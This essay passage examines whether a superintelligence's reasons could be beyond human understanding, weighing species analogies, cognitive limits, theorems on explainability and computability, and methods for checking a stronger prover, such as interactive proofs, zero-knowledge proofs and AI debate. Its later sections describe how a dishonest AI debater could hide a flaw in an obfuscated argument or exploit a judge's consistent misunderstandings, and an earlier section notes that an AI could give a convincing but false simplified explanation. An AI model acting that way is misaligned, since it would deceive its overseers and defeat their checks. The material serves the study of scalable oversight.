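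Another participant in the discussion compared species by their ability to explain rather than to understand. A fish can't explain anything to an amoeba, but people can convey simple goals to a chimpanzee and let a dog know what they dislike. The ability to explain seems to grow with intelligence, so a superintelligence should be extraordinarily good at it. Neither this trend nor the earlier one deserves much weight, because each rests on three or four cases. Also, no species less intelligent than us has a language like ours, so none of them could ask what a word means.

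The first participant replied that an AGI might think in a richer "meta-language" and find our language as inadequate as we find the calls of apes. That is possible, but when English has been inadequate before, people have added the words and notation they needed.

Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* makes the most careful use of the comparison. It assumes that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to ants, and imagines the memoirs of humans who somehow came to serve ants. In one memoir, the humans may only give the ants information. They can convey where the food and the predators are, but they cannot explain infectious disease, and the ants are helpless when a fungus arrives. In another, the humans may act, but only in ways that ants would recognise. They steer infected ants away from the colony, but they may not use an antifungal drug, and many colonies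 collapse. In the last, a Council for the Determination of Counterfactual Ant Preferences has concluded that ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light, and engineers build the spaceships because asking the ants is hopeless.

Conitzer uses ants because no human can give an example of an option that humans could never have thought of. The memoirs show how little control the ants would have, but they can't show that people would be in the same position, and the fungus suggests a difference. Like the ants, people in 1600 didn't know that microbes cause disease. No visitor could explain this to an ant, but one from our time could have explained it to those people, just as one could have explained the air conditioner to people in the 11th century.

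Conitzer takes this kind of reply seriously and finds it plausible that language and culture will let people reach ever further, but doubts that everything significant is within our reach. As evidence that something might lie beyond us, Conitzer mentions quantum physics, because people seem to have made little progress in a century towards a good intuitive grasp of it. But this is evidence about intuition, and physicists can still follow the reasons for a quantum prediction, as they can for the edges of a tesseract, while an ant can't follow any part of either.

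The comparison with ants and chimpanzees fails because people have language. They could at least begin to discuss a superintelligence's reasons with it, though language doesn't guarantee that they could finish the discussion. Nagel's nine-year-olds, who can talk but will never learn relativity, are a closer comparison, and nobody has shown that adults don't have similar limits.

### Ranking possible worlds

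People in these arguments rarely say what a successful explanation would achieve. In the discussion about the tower of species, one participant proposed a test. Suppose an AGI explains its goals and ethics to a person, then writes a thousand words on each of several possible futures and asks the person to rank them as the AGI would. If the person ranks them more accurately than they would have before the explanation, it has worked, at least partly. The participant expected their own ranking to improve, but didn't expect to be able to do anything equivalent with a chimpanzee.

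With 10 futures, there are 45 pairs to put in order. Someone who guessed would get about half of them right. If a person got 30 right after an hour's explanation and 38 after a month's, they would have understood more after the month, though not everything. Understanding is a matter of degree on this test, so a dog that has learned what its owner dislikes would count as partly understanding its owner.

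The test also partly gets around Vinge's principle, because a person who can't work out how to bring about any of the futures might still be able to tell which of two described futures the machine would choose. It would also help distinguish slow progress from a fixed limit. If a person's score kept rising slowly with more teaching, they would still be making progress. If every student stopped at 38, whoever taught them and however long they studied, there would be some reason to suspect a limit.

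The participant who believed in the tower rejected the set-up, arguing that the AGI couldn't put such futures into human language at all. That may be true of some futures, but presumably not of all those that affect people, since people would have to live in them.

A more serious problem is that the test measures prediction, and a person can predict the machine's choices without following its reasons. They might notice that it favors futures with more forests and score well without learning what the forests are for. A better test would include futures in which the stated reasons and the obvious patterns lead to different predictions.

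### Five variables at once

Psychologists have measured at least one limit that might matter here. Suppose fertiliser adds 1 kilo to a tomato plant's yield in dry soil and 4 kilos in wet soil. This is a two-way interaction, because the effect of the fertiliser depends on the water. If this difference in its effect is bigger in sun than in shade, the interaction is three-way. To understand it, a person has to consider all three variables together.

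Halford, Baker and colleagues (2005), in *How Many Variables Can Humans Process?*, tested people on interactions between variables because people can't easily split these into smaller tasks. They showed academics who were used to reading such graphs invented data with two to five variables, and timed them as they completed sentences describing the pattern. Accuracy and speed dropped significantly between three variables and four, and with five variables the participants did no better than chance. Some said they kept losing information. The researchers concluded that four variables are about the most people can process at once.

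People can get around part of this limit with notation. If the four tomato plants yield 2 and 3 kilos in dry soil and 4 and 8 in wet soil, the size of the interaction is 8 − 4 − 3 + 2 = 3. With five variables that each take two values, there are 2⁵ = 32 yields, and the calculation adds 16 of them and subtracts the other 16. A child could do this arithmetic but would have no idea what pattern the result described.

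Grouping, such as treating the difference of two squares as a single idea, helps more with understanding, but it hides the parts. An engineer who thinks about "speed" has to separate it into distance and time again to work out what happens when a journey takes half as long. This is easy when there is only one group to take apart. People seem to be able to take apart most of what they know one group at a time, which is how someone who can handle four variables at once can design an airliner.

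Grouping fails when everything depends on everything else. In the same online discussion, someone suggested that some useful ideas might take 100,000 pages to write down, with no shorter version possible and no page making sense unless the reader has most of the others in mind. Nobody has produced such an idea, though it is hard to see how a human could.

Suppose a medical system recommends a combination of five drugs because of the way all five interact. It could show a doctor the predicted results of all 32 possible combinations, with the recommended one coming out best. That would be a good reason for the recommendation, but the doctor might never understand why the fifth drug helps only when the patient takes the other four.

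### Could anyone recognise the achievement?

David Manheim, who writes about AI risk, has asked whether the idea of achievements that no human could recognise as such is coherent. He considers a city designed by a superintelligence. A city is for its residents, so one that no resident could find their way around would be a bad city, however brilliant the design. A superhuman composer, on the other hand, might write music that sounded like static to every human, and it is unclear whether anybody could tell if it was brilliant or meaningless.

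One reply was that people could at least test whether the static had any structure by seeing if other programs could predict or compress it. An encrypted message also looks like noise until somebody decrypts it. But finding structure would show only that the music wasn't random, not that it was an achievement, since even an encrypted shopping list has structure.

The idea seems coherent. Nagel's nine-year-olds could look at Einstein's equations for gravity and see only scribbles, but the equations would still be an achievement. If somebody used them to build a satellite navigation system, though, the nine-year-olds would notice that they no longer got lost, so they could tell that somebody had achieved something, but not what it was.

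Manheim came to think that the music was a poor example, and that the real question is whether important problems have solutions that a superintelligence could reliably understand and humans couldn't. He mentions treatments that reverse ageing. To develop one without decades-long trials, a system might need to predict its long-term effects on the human body, which is enormously complicated. If the treatment worked, people would eventually recognise that, because the patients would stay healthy. But the first patients would have to decide long before then whether to take it, and they would want to know why they should.

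## Do mathematical theorems show that a superintelligence would be incomprehensible?

Philosophers haven't settled whether some explanations are permanently beyond human minds, but some computer scientists think that mathematics can. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence*, makes two claims about advanced AI:

- Unexplainability: for certain decisions, nobody can provide an explanation that is both 100% accurate and comprehensible.
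- Incomprehensibility: for certain decisions, no human could completely understand any explanation that is 100% accurate.

These are nearly the same claim. If a decision has no explanation that is both accurate and comprehensible, people can't comprehend any of its accurate explanations. Yampolskiy separates them because the first is about what a system can tell people and the second is about what people can understand.

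A single decision of this sort would make both claims true, as with the thesis of opacity in principle. But Yampolskiy's standard is much stricter than being able to follow the reasons, because the explanation must be perfectly accurate and people must understand it completely. Whether the claims are true therefore depends heavily on what a perfectly accurate explanation must include.

### A loan with 100 features

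Yampolskiy's example is a neural network that approves or rejects loan applications based on 100 facts about the applicant. An explanation that listed all 100 facts and every weight would be accurate but useless. One that mentioned only the top two facts would be easy to follow, but Yampolskiy considers it inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and the decision might have been different without them.

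Whether the short explanation is inaccurate depends on what it claims. Suppose the bank uses a points system in which everyone starts with 700 points and needs 600 to get a loan. An applicant loses 250 points for a recent bankruptcy and a lack of income, and each of the other 98 features can add at most one point. The applicant can't score more than 700 − 250 + 98 = 548, so the bank would refuse the loan whatever the other features were. "We refused you because of the bankruptcy and the lack of income" doesn't explain the exact score, which the applicant probably didn't ask about, but it is a completely accurate reason for the refusal even though it leaves out 98 features.

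If the bankruptcy and the lack of income lowered the score by only 150 points, the other features could bring it up to 648, and Yampolskiy's objection would apply. The bank might say that the other 98 features added a total of 20 points, which wasn't enough. That explanation would be true and short but not very informative. A real neural network is harder to summarise, because the effect of one feature can depend on the values of many others, so there may be no separate points to add up.

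### Most strings cannot be shortened

Yampolskiy also makes a general argument that compares explaining a decision to compressing a file. An explanation has to be simpler than the complete model, or it would just copy the model, but it has to keep all the information relevant to the decision. He treats this as lossless compression, which shortens a file so that a program can restore every bit. A single long number can encode the model and its data, and mathematicians have proved that some numbers can't be compressed without loss.

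The proof only requires counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. To shorten one of them by at least *k* bits, somebody needs a description with at most *n* − *k* bits. The number of such descriptions, including the empty one, is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1.

Each description can stand for only one string, because otherwise a program couldn't tell which string to restore. So fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ of the 2ⁿ strings can be shortened by at least *k* bits, which is fewer than one in 2ᵏ⁻¹. For *k* = 10, that is fewer than one in 512. This is true even of strings a million bits long, which losing 10 bits would shorten by only a thousandth of a percent. A superintelligence couldn't exceed this limit, because the proof doesn't depend on how clever the compressor is.

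But this bound is about strings in general, nearly all of which look like the results of tossing a coin, and people rarely want an explanation of those. The things they do want explained usually have some structure. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest program that prints it. The first million digits of π look random, but their Kolmogorov complexity is low because a short program can calculate them. The same is true of a network that learns chess purely by playing against itself. Its weights might fill a large file, but anyone with the rules of chess, the training program and the random numbers it used could produce them again. (For a language model, they would also need the training data, which can take up more space than the model.)

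A short description may not help anyone understand the network. In 1998, Hernández-Orallo and Minaya-Collado proposed a measure called *k*-incomprehensibility to address this problem. In a passage that Yampolskiy quotes, they point out that Kolmogorov complexity measures the amount of information in something but not how hard it is to understand. Their measure is for good explanations that are hard to learn, which is different from how far a string can be compressed or how long it takes to compute. Someone who had never heard of π could study its digits for years without finding the short program that generates them. The measure provides a scale of difficulty, but it doesn't prove that any explanation is too hard for people. The same person might still understand the digits once a teacher explained what π is.

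### What can an explanation leave out?

Yampolskiy requires an explanation to keep the information *relevant* to the decision, but lossless compression keeps all of it. *The Structure of Opacity* (2025), an essay on what a superintelligence could not work out, argues that every useful compression serves a purpose. A subway map is excellent for getting from Brooklyn to Queens, and omitting the hills doesn't make it inaccurate, even though it is useless for finding them.

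Yampolskiy writes that an ideal explanation would prove that the decision was correct. He imagines a chess program that explains a queen sacrifice by showing that it forces checkmate in 12 moves. This explanation leaves out almost everything, including the program's weights and the positions it searched. If the opponent has only one legal reply each time, the proof is a single sequence of moves, which any club player could follow. With three replies each time, the proof has to cover 3¹¹ = 177,147 sequences. Such a proof can be too long to read, but its length depends on the position, not on the size of the program.

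The single sequence is a counterexample to Yampolskiy's conclusion that a non-trivial explanation can't be both accurate and understandable. (His acknowledgements joke that his own paper is accurately explained and completely comprehensible.)

He is right that leaving things out creates a risk. A five-year-old who asks where babies come from might hear about a seed and an egg, or about a stork. Both explanations are simple, but only the first is a simplified version of the truth. An advanced AI could give any adult a false but convincing explanation, as the stork story is for a child. People who accept simplified explanations therefore need some way to find out what they hide.

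Yampolskiy considers letting a system make only decisions that it can explain, but objects that it would then miss the best decisions. Sometimes that loss would be acceptable. A hospital might reasonably prefer a treatment that works 90% of the time, for reasons its doctors understand, to one that works 91% of the time for reasons nobody can follow.

Later work makes the conflict between accuracy and simplicity more precise. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, prove that if an AI performs well in a complex environment, it can't have an explanation that is both interpretable and completely faithful. By a completely faithful explanation, they mean one from which a program could calculate the probability of every output for every input, as precisely as anyone liked. Interpretability is hard to define, so they rely on the fact that an interpretable explanation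 must at least be short. Ignoring some small terms, their inequality is

*L* + *S* ≥ *C*.

Here *L* is the length of the explanation in bits, and *S* measures how unlikely the AI considers the right outputs, so a better AI has a smaller *S*. *C* is the average length of the shortest program that turns an input into the right output. The inequality holds because anyone with the faithful explanation could use the AI's probabilities to encode the right outputs, with shorter codes for likelier ones. The explanation and the code together would form a program that produces the output, so they can't be shorter than the shortest such program.

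This sets a surprisingly low minimum. *C* can't be much more than the length of an output, because a program can always contain the output and print it. If a chatbot's answers are about a page long, the inequality never requires a faithful explanation to be much longer than a page. A real explanation would surely be far longer, but the theorem doesn't show this. Suzuki and Wang recommend explaining only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use, which is roughly what the bank did when it mentioned the bankruptcy.

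*The Limits of AI Explainability* (2025) proves that any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong somewhere, and that a perfect explanation needs the model's full Kolmogorov complexity. That complexity can be small even when the model's behaviour is hard to understand. For example, a perfect chess player could consider every possible continuation and choose a move that leads to the best result. This rule, together with the rules of chess and a way of choosing between equally good moves, describes the player's behaviour completely, but it wouldn't help anybody see why a particular move was good.

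### Programs that do the opposite

Some theorems concern what people can work out about a program. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) cites Rice's theorem, which concerns properties of what a program does, such as whether it ever prints "hello". If some programs have such a property and others don't, no method can correctly decide, for every program, whether the program has that property.

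Rice's theorem follows from Turing's proof that no method can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop. Suppose somebody had a perfect test for whether a program ever prints "hello". To find out whether a program *P* stops, they could write a new program that runs *P* with its output suppressed and then prints "hello". The new program would print "hello" only if *P* stopped, so the test would tell them whether any program stops, which Turing proved impossible.

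Rice's theorem means that no single method can check a given behavior for every program, but people can still prove how particular programs behave. Charlesworth (2014), in *The Comprehensibility Theorem and the Foundations of Artificial Intelligence*, describes a program that looks for positive whole numbers with *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* and *n* greater than 2, and stops if it finds any. The program can be less than two dozen lines long, and any programmer could understand each line. But mathematicians needed more than 350 years to show that it never stops, because this is Fermat's Last Theorem. Rice's theorem didn't prevent Andrew Wiles from proving it. *The Structure of Opacity* describes such results as "about the worst case, not about your case". Software can also prove that some parts of an operating system will always stop.

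Charlesworth's own theorem has more to do with understanding. He introduces it with a game in which two players receive the text of a program and have to say whether it will stop. One player, *S*, is a piece of software. The other, *A*, could be one person, all of humanity, or people with computers. Somebody then writes a program called CheckMate, which runs *S* on CheckMate's own text. If *S* answers that CheckMate will stop, CheckMate runs forever, and if *S* answers that it will run forever, it stops. If *S* never answers, CheckMate waits forever. So *S* either answers wrongly or never answers, and if *A* can work out which, *A* knows what CheckMate will do.

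According to the theorem, if *A* can correctly deduce certain facts about *S*, then *A* can also deduce that there is a problem of this kind that *A* can settle and *S* can't. *A* has to be able to deduce, for every program, whether *S* gives a wrong answer about it. *A* also has to be able to deduce the answer whenever it is provable, and to draw some simple consequences. All the proofs must be possible in a formal system that meets certain conditions. Only *A*'s deductions about *S* must be correct, so *A* can make any number of mistakes about other things.

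It follows that if a superintelligence could settle every such problem that humanity can, humanity could not deduce all of these facts about it. This limit is real, but it applies to a very demanding kind of knowledge. People would have to be able to check every answer that the system might give about infinitely many programs. If it answered that the Fermat program never stops, they would have to be able to prove Fermat's Last Theorem. They would fail if they couldn't check even one answer, however well they followed the system's reasons for the others. Charlesworth originally stated the theorem using the word "understand", but later replaced it with "deduce" for clarity.

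Charlesworth's *Definitively Identifying an Inherent Limitation to Actual Cognition* (2019) examines whether people could fully comprehend the inputs and outputs of their own thinking. It concludes that either human thinking isn't computational or people have a "blind spot" about it, or both. The result also applies to a group of people trying to understand an AI that accurately simulated them. But this wouldn't make the AI incomprehensible, since the same limit already applies to people's understanding of themselves, and they follow one another's reasons every day.

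The same trick can also produce a question that people can answer and an AI can't. In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) consider an AI that never makes a false claim but can answer "don't know". In the simplest version of their argument, somebody writes a program that runs forever if the AI says it will stop, and otherwise stops. The AI can't say that the program will stop, because the program would then run forever and the claim would be false. So the program stops, and anyone who trusts the AI to be accurate can prove this in a few lines. This hardly matters in practice, but it shows that theorems of this kind don't simply measure how far a machine's abilities exceed ours.

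### Complex predictors

Legg (2006) proves in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* that very powerful predictors must be complex. Legg considers programs that read a sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit, with unlimited time and data. A predictor learns a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes. But for any predictor, there is a slightly longer program that runs it and prints the opposite of each guess, so the predictor gets every digit of that sequence wrong. A predictor that can learn *every* sequence with a Kolmogorov complexity of up to *n* bits must therefore have a complexity of at least roughly *n* bits itself.

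Consistent with the theorem, a simple predictor can learn some complex sequences. For example, a program that always guesses 0 will learn a sequence that begins with a million random digits and continues with 0s forever. A superintelligence might do very well in our world even if it couldn't learn every sequence up to some level of complexity, which would include sequences designed to defeat it.

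A complex predictor can also be easy to understand. Legg describes one that is only a little more complex than the theorem requires. It runs all programs of up to *n* bits side by side, compares what they print with the digits so far, and copies the next digit from one that matches. Almost all of its complexity comes from the count of those programs that go on printing forever, which it uses to determine how many to wait for. No general method can calculate this number, but its purpose is easy to understand.

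Legg also shows that Gödel's incompleteness theorem limits what mathematicians can prove about powerful predictors beyond a moderate level of complexity. This limit applies even if they have the complete program.

### Unprovable truths and larger minds

Kurt Gödel proved in 1931 that if a formal system is consistent, includes basic arithmetic, and has proofs that a computer can check, then some true statements about whole numbers can't be proved in it. Yampolskiy suggests matching an AI's decisions with statements about whole numbers, and explanations with proofs. Some decisions would then have no explanation, just as some true statements have no proof. He admits that the matching might not preserve what the decisions mean.

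A more serious problem is that the AI wouldn't have a proof either. If it acted on an unprovable statement, it might have other evidence, which it could show to people. Or it might have used additional axioms, and people could ask what they were and why it accepted them. Otherwise it would be guessing, and there would be no reasoning for people to understand.

Yampolskiy also argues that a human brain has a finite number of possible states, and that some minds have so many more that no human could fully understand them. But understanding a system doesn't require a separate brain state for each of its states. A mechanical counter with enough wheels would have more positions than a brain has states. A child could still learn how it works: when a wheel goes past 9, it returns to 0 and the next wheel moves up by one.

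He also suggests that people couldn't grasp any concept that required an IQ above 250, since nobody has ever scored so high. But IQ scores measure how rare a person's performance is compared with other people's, not which concepts they can understand. On the usual scale, 250 is ten standard deviations above the average, and in a normal distribution about one person in 10²³ would score that high.

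### Does accuracy make a system harder to understand?

Li (2026), in *On the Dynamics of Observation and Semantics*, bases a similar conclusion on physics. No agent has enough energy to keep track of every detail of the world, so it has to group details into categories. For example, a person describes a gas by its temperature and pressure rather than by the position of each molecule. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases heat of at least *k*·*T*·ln 2, where *T* is the temperature and *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Li postulates that an agent with power *P* can't process a change in a time Δ*t* if its complexity in bits is greater than about

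*B* = *P*Δ*t* / (*k*·*T*·ln 2).

A superintelligence with a much larger *B* could take in as a single step what people would experience only as an opaque process. People could check that its strategies worked but never know why they did. Li concludes that as a system's predictions approach the best possible accuracy, its interpretability to a fixed observer "must strictly decrease".

*B* is far too high to explain the limits of human understanding. Li gives the brain's power as about 20 watts, and at body temperature Landauer's principle allows about 7 × 10²¹ bits a second. A model with a trillion weights of 16 bits each takes up 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. If *B* were the limit, people could absorb the whole model in about two billionths of a second. They struggle with an interaction between five variables, so their limits must come from the way the brain works.

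The limit also applies only to single steps. Li accepts that agents can represent very complicated things by combining simple parts, but says that some strategies might be irreducible, with no chain of human-sized steps leading to them. The paper doesn't show that such strategies exist. A strategy with no short description needs many steps, but none of them has to be large. People might still fail to see how all the steps fit together, though this would be due to the limits of human memory and attention.

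Greater accuracy also doesn't always make a predictor harder to understand. The best predictor of the sequence 010101… is perfect and also one of the easiest to explain. Newton's theory of gravity was more accurate than many earlier accounts of planetary motion, and it explained falling apples with the same law.

Li's main example is a move by AlphaGo, the program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first thought the move was a mistake and later recognised it as decisive, which suggests they had understood at least part of the point. Li even argues that core logic and high-level principles are common to intelligences of every size, because simple ideas take few resources for any of them to handle. If that is right, people could follow a superintelligence's general reasons, even if the details were too fine for them to grasp.

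### How long can a reason be?

Suzuki and Wang's inequality limits complete descriptions of what a system does. Rice's and Charlesworth's theorems limit what people can deduce about all its possible behaviour, and Legg's result limits how simple a general predictor can be. So even someone with full access to the mechanism may not be able to summarise it or foresee everything it will do. But none of these results prevents people from following the reason for a particular conclusion. A chess player, for example, can follow a forced checkmate without knowing how the program found it.

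One mathematical limit does apply to reasons, and it also follows from Turing's work. No formula can give, from the length of any provable statement, a maximum length for its shortest proof. For example, some provable statements with *n* symbols have no proof shorter than 2ⁿ symbols, and the same is true if 2ⁿ is replaced by any other formula. If a formula for the maximum length existed, we could use it to find out whether any program stops. If a program stops, the statement "this program stops" has a proof, since a record of the program's run is enough. So we could check every possible proof up to the maximum length, and if none of them worked, we would know that the program never stops. Turing showed that no method can do this for every program, so no such formula exists.

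A superintelligence could therefore prove a one-sentence statement with a proof too long for anyone to read in a lifetime. The proof would be opaque in practice, though people might be able to check it without reading it all. The theorem also doesn't show how often the questions people care about require such long proofs. Mathematicians have read Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, which takes more than a hundred pages to prove a one-line statement.

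## Can people check reasoning that they could not have produced?

People can sometimes check a result without following the reasoning behind it. For example, anyone can confirm a factorisation by multiplying the factors, even if they would never have found them. Since the 1980s, computer scientists have discovered much less intuitive ways to check the work of a more powerful system.

### Finding and checking

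*Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses Sudoku to show the difference between finding a solution and checking one. A difficult grid can take an hour to fill in, but a person can check a finished one just by making sure that every row, column and box contains each digit from 1 to 9.

As problems get bigger, finding an answer becomes far harder than checking one. In the blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow imagines that somebody at Meta has to find 300 Facebook users who are all friends with each other. If a colleague suggests a group, a computer can check all 44,850 pairs in an instant. But even among 1,000 users there are about 5 × 10²⁶³ possible groups of 300, and nobody knows a method much faster than trying them all.

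NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a computer can quickly check the evidence for a "yes". P is the class of yes-or-no questions that a computer can quickly answer without being given any evidence. "Quickly" means that the number of steps grows like a fixed power of the problem's size *n*, such as *n*², rather than like 2ⁿ.

If P ≠ NP, then for some problems checking is easier than finding. P ≠ NP is an assumption here, because nobody has proved it as of early December 2026, although most computer scientists believe it. Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, put his confidence at 96%. He had lowered it from 97% to 95% after AI systems refuted a stronger conjecture about how long such problems take, and he raised it again when they proved an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP. According to Basu and Sabin, Aaronson now feels that a proof "is not far", while Fortnow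 doesn't expect to see one in his lifetime. If P and NP were the same, and somebody found a practical method, ordinary computers could find any solution they could check.

### Questioning a stronger mind

Suppose an AI claims that Facebook contains *no* group of 300 mutual friends. It can't support this by presenting a group, but it might be able to convince people through an interactive proof, in which a checker with limited time asks a powerful but untrusted prover random questions. The prover can answer every question correctly if the claim is true, but the checker will almost certainly find an error in the answers if it is false.

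The simplest example uses two balls that look identical to a colour-blind man. His friend says that one is red and the other green. He holds one in each hand and shows them to her. Then he puts his hands behind his back, decides at random whether to swap the balls, shows them to her again, and asks whether he swapped them. She can always tell if the colours differ. If the balls are the same colour, she can only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row is 1/2²⁰, or about one in a million.

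By then he can be practically certain that the colours differ, though he has never seen how. This assumes that there is no mirror behind him and that the balls are otherwise identical, because she could also have told them apart by a scratch. Aaronson points out that such proofs often depend on a belief about what the prover can't do.

Aaronson describes a mathematical version with King Arthur and the wizard Merlin. Arthur has two networks, each with 10,000 points joined by lines, and Merlin claims that no relabelling of the points would turn one into the other. The number of relabellings has more than 35,000 digits, so Arthur can't try them all. Instead, he secretly picks one of the networks, scrambles its labels and asks Merlin which one it was. If Merlin's claim is false, scrambled copies of the two networks look exactly alike, and Merlin can only guess, however intelligent he is.

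Random questions can also expose a false total when there are too many numbers to add up. Suppose two switches, *x* and *y*, each equal 0 when off and 1 when on. The formula *x* + *y* − *xy* equals 1 if at least one switch is on and 0 if neither is. Its sum over all four settings is 3, the number of settings with at least one switch on. Its sum over *y* alone is *x* + 1, which equals 1 when *x* = 0 and 2 when *x* = 1, and these values also add up to 3.

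A prover who claims that the total is 4 has to replace *x* + 1 with a formula whose values at *x* = 0 and *x* = 1 add up to 4, such as 2*x* + 1. The checker then picks a random value of *x*, say 10, for which the prover's formula gives 21. The checker puts *x* = 10 into the original formula, adds up the results for *y* = 0 and *y* = 1, and gets 10 + 1 = 11, so the prover was lying. Two different straight lines cross at most once, so nearly any value of *x* would have exposed the lie.

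One hundred switches have about 10³⁰ possible settings, but the same method takes only 100 rounds. In each round the checker picks a random number for one more switch, and at the end calculates a single value. The calculation uses clock-style arithmetic, which keeps the numbers manageable. If the method uses curves that cross at most three times instead of lines, and the checker picks from 10³¹ numbers, a liar's chance of getting through all 100 rounds is less than one in 10²⁸.

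The checker learns the right total by asking about switches set to 10, or to a 30-digit number. No switch has such a setting, so the prover's answers give the checker very little insight into why the total is what it is.

In 1990 Adi Shamir, building on other people's work, proved how far this kind of questioning can go. His theorem, IP = PSPACE, states that two sets of questions are the same. IP contains the questions that a prover of unlimited power can settle for a limited checker in a conversation. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer could answer with a moderate amount of memory, even if it needed far longer than the age of the universe. For example, a limited mind could question an unlimited one to learn who would win a Go game with a fixed limit on its length if both players were perfect, and could be almost certain that the answer was true.

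The questions must be random, because a prover who knew them all in advance could write down the answers, and the conversation would be no more useful than a written proof. The theorem also assumes that the prover has unlimited computing power. An honest prover might have to go through all 10³⁰ settings of the switches, and no real computer could do that, however intelligent the program running on it.

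Spot checks also work on written proofs, even those too long for anyone to read. The prover must first rewrite the proof in a longer form that spreads any mistake throughout the text. A checker who reads a fixed number of randomly chosen bits then has at least an even chance of catching an attempt to prove something false. Twenty independent checks reduce the risk of missing it to one in a million, however long the proof is.

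### Convinced without understanding

The colour-blind man learns nothing from his friend's answers except that her claim is true. She only tells him whether he swapped the balls, which he already knew. Computer scientists call this a zero-knowledge proof. Even a video of the game wouldn't let him convince anyone else, because the two of them could have agreed on the swaps beforehand.

Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson showed that every mathematical statement with an ordinary proof also has a zero-knowledge proof of comparable size. The prover first turns the statement into a map. A prover who knows a proof can colour it with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match.

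The prover then shuffles the three colours at random and covers each country with a cup. The checker chooses two neighbours, lifts their cups and sees whether the colours differ. The prover shuffles the colours again, and they repeat this many times. If the map can't be coloured properly, at least one pair of neighbours must match. On a map with 100 borders, each round has at least a 1% chance of exposing a cheating prover, and after 1,400 rounds the chance of going undetected is below one in a million. The checker sees only pairs of different colours chosen at random. On a computer, encryption replaces the cups, so the method relies on nobody being able to break the encryption.

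Aaronson imagined somebody who had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, and was afraid that others would steal the credit. That person could make an expert statistically certain that they had a proof without revealing anything about it except an upper limit on its length.

A superintelligence could do the same with any theorem it had proved. Its reasons might be far beyond human understanding, or they might be short and simple but deliberately withheld. The checker would be equally convinced in both cases and couldn't tell them apart.

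### Debates between AI systems

These methods need a precise mathematical claim, and most questions people would ask a superintelligence aren't like that. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) tried to extend the idea to ordinary questions. Two AI systems give answers and take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which one gave more true and useful information. The systems train by competing to win these debates. The proposal depends on the claim that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

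One of their examples is counting primes. There are 50,847,534 primes below a billion. Suppose one debater, Alice, says there are 50,847,535. She has to say how many are in each half of the range, and because her two counts must add up to her total, at least one of them is wrong. Her opponent, Bob, points to a wrong one, and she has to divide that half in the same way. After about 30 rounds they disagree about a single number, which the judge can test. The judge only has to add some numbers and test one for primality, because Bob does the hard work of finding the mistake.

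A judge with limited time could settle any question in PSPACE by judging a long enough debate between ideal debaters. Irving and colleagues call this only an analogy for debates with human judges. They also tested debate on pictures of handwritten digits, with a simple program as the judge. Given six random pixels, the program identified the digit correctly 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a liar took turns revealing the six pixels, it chose the honest debater's answer for 88.9% of the pictures, even though the liar was credited with a picture if any of the nine wrong digits won.

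Judges can reach the right verdict in a debate without following the reasons for it. Irving and colleagues describe the full reason for an answer as an enormous tree of points and counterpoints. A debate follows one path through the tree, and that path is good evidence about the rest because strong opponents chose it. Similarly, a novice can learn which of two Go professionals is better by looking at the final score.

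A judge might be able to follow an argument without knowing what its words mean. Irving and colleagues imagine a debate about a proof thousands of pages long that comes down to a dispute over "functors" and "left adjoints". Alice and Bob agree that the free functor is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique, but Alice denies that the free functor is unique. A judge who has never heard of a functor can still see that Alice has contradicted herself and lost. Irving and colleagues expected this example to make readers uneasy, and they warned that the approach works only for concepts that people can handle by fixed rules. Much human reasoning uses concepts that nobody has reduced to rules.

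Real judges also make mistakes. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) treats a person who questions a single AI as the checker in an interactive proof, and its guarantees depend on how often the person makes a mistake in a check. Suppose the colour-blind man misremembers one swap in 20. His honest friend would appear to answer all 20 rounds correctly only 36% of the time. If he requires only 16 right answers out of 20, she will nearly always pass, but someone guessing would pass about once in 170 attempts instead of once in a million. He could fix this by playing more rounds, as long as his mistakes were random. If the same misunderstanding affected every round, more rounds wouldn't help, and a clever prover might look for such misunderstandings.

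### Flaws that nobody can find

Bob caught Alice's false count because he could count primes himself. Sometimes neither debater can find the flaw in an argument, even if both know that it has one. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

Suppose Alice and Bob are debating before a judge, and Alice claims that a certain 600-digit number is prime. She divides the possible factors into 1,000 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. The number is actually the product of two huge primes, and the smaller one is in one of the ranges. Bob can run a quick test that shows the number isn't prime, so he knows that one of the 1,000 claims is false. But to find out which one, he would have to factor the number, which could take longer than the age of the universe. Here he could win by showing the judge his test. On most questions he would have no such test, and the judge would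 hear 1,000 plausible claims and no specific objection.

The earlier *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) avoids the problem by having the debaters write out the complete argument in steps that a person could judge. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting how and why every part works. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025) wanted to keep debates short, so in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* they changed Bob's job. He now gives each claim a probability instead of having to find the false one, and Alice has to pick a probability that she thinks is wrong and say whether it is too high or too low.

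In the example, Bob could give each range a 99.9% chance of containing no factor, which is right if one claim in 1,000 is false. If Alice doesn't know where the factor is either, she gains nothing on average by disputing any of his numbers, and Bob wins. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can do this against a dishonest Alice on average, with computing power comparable to hers.

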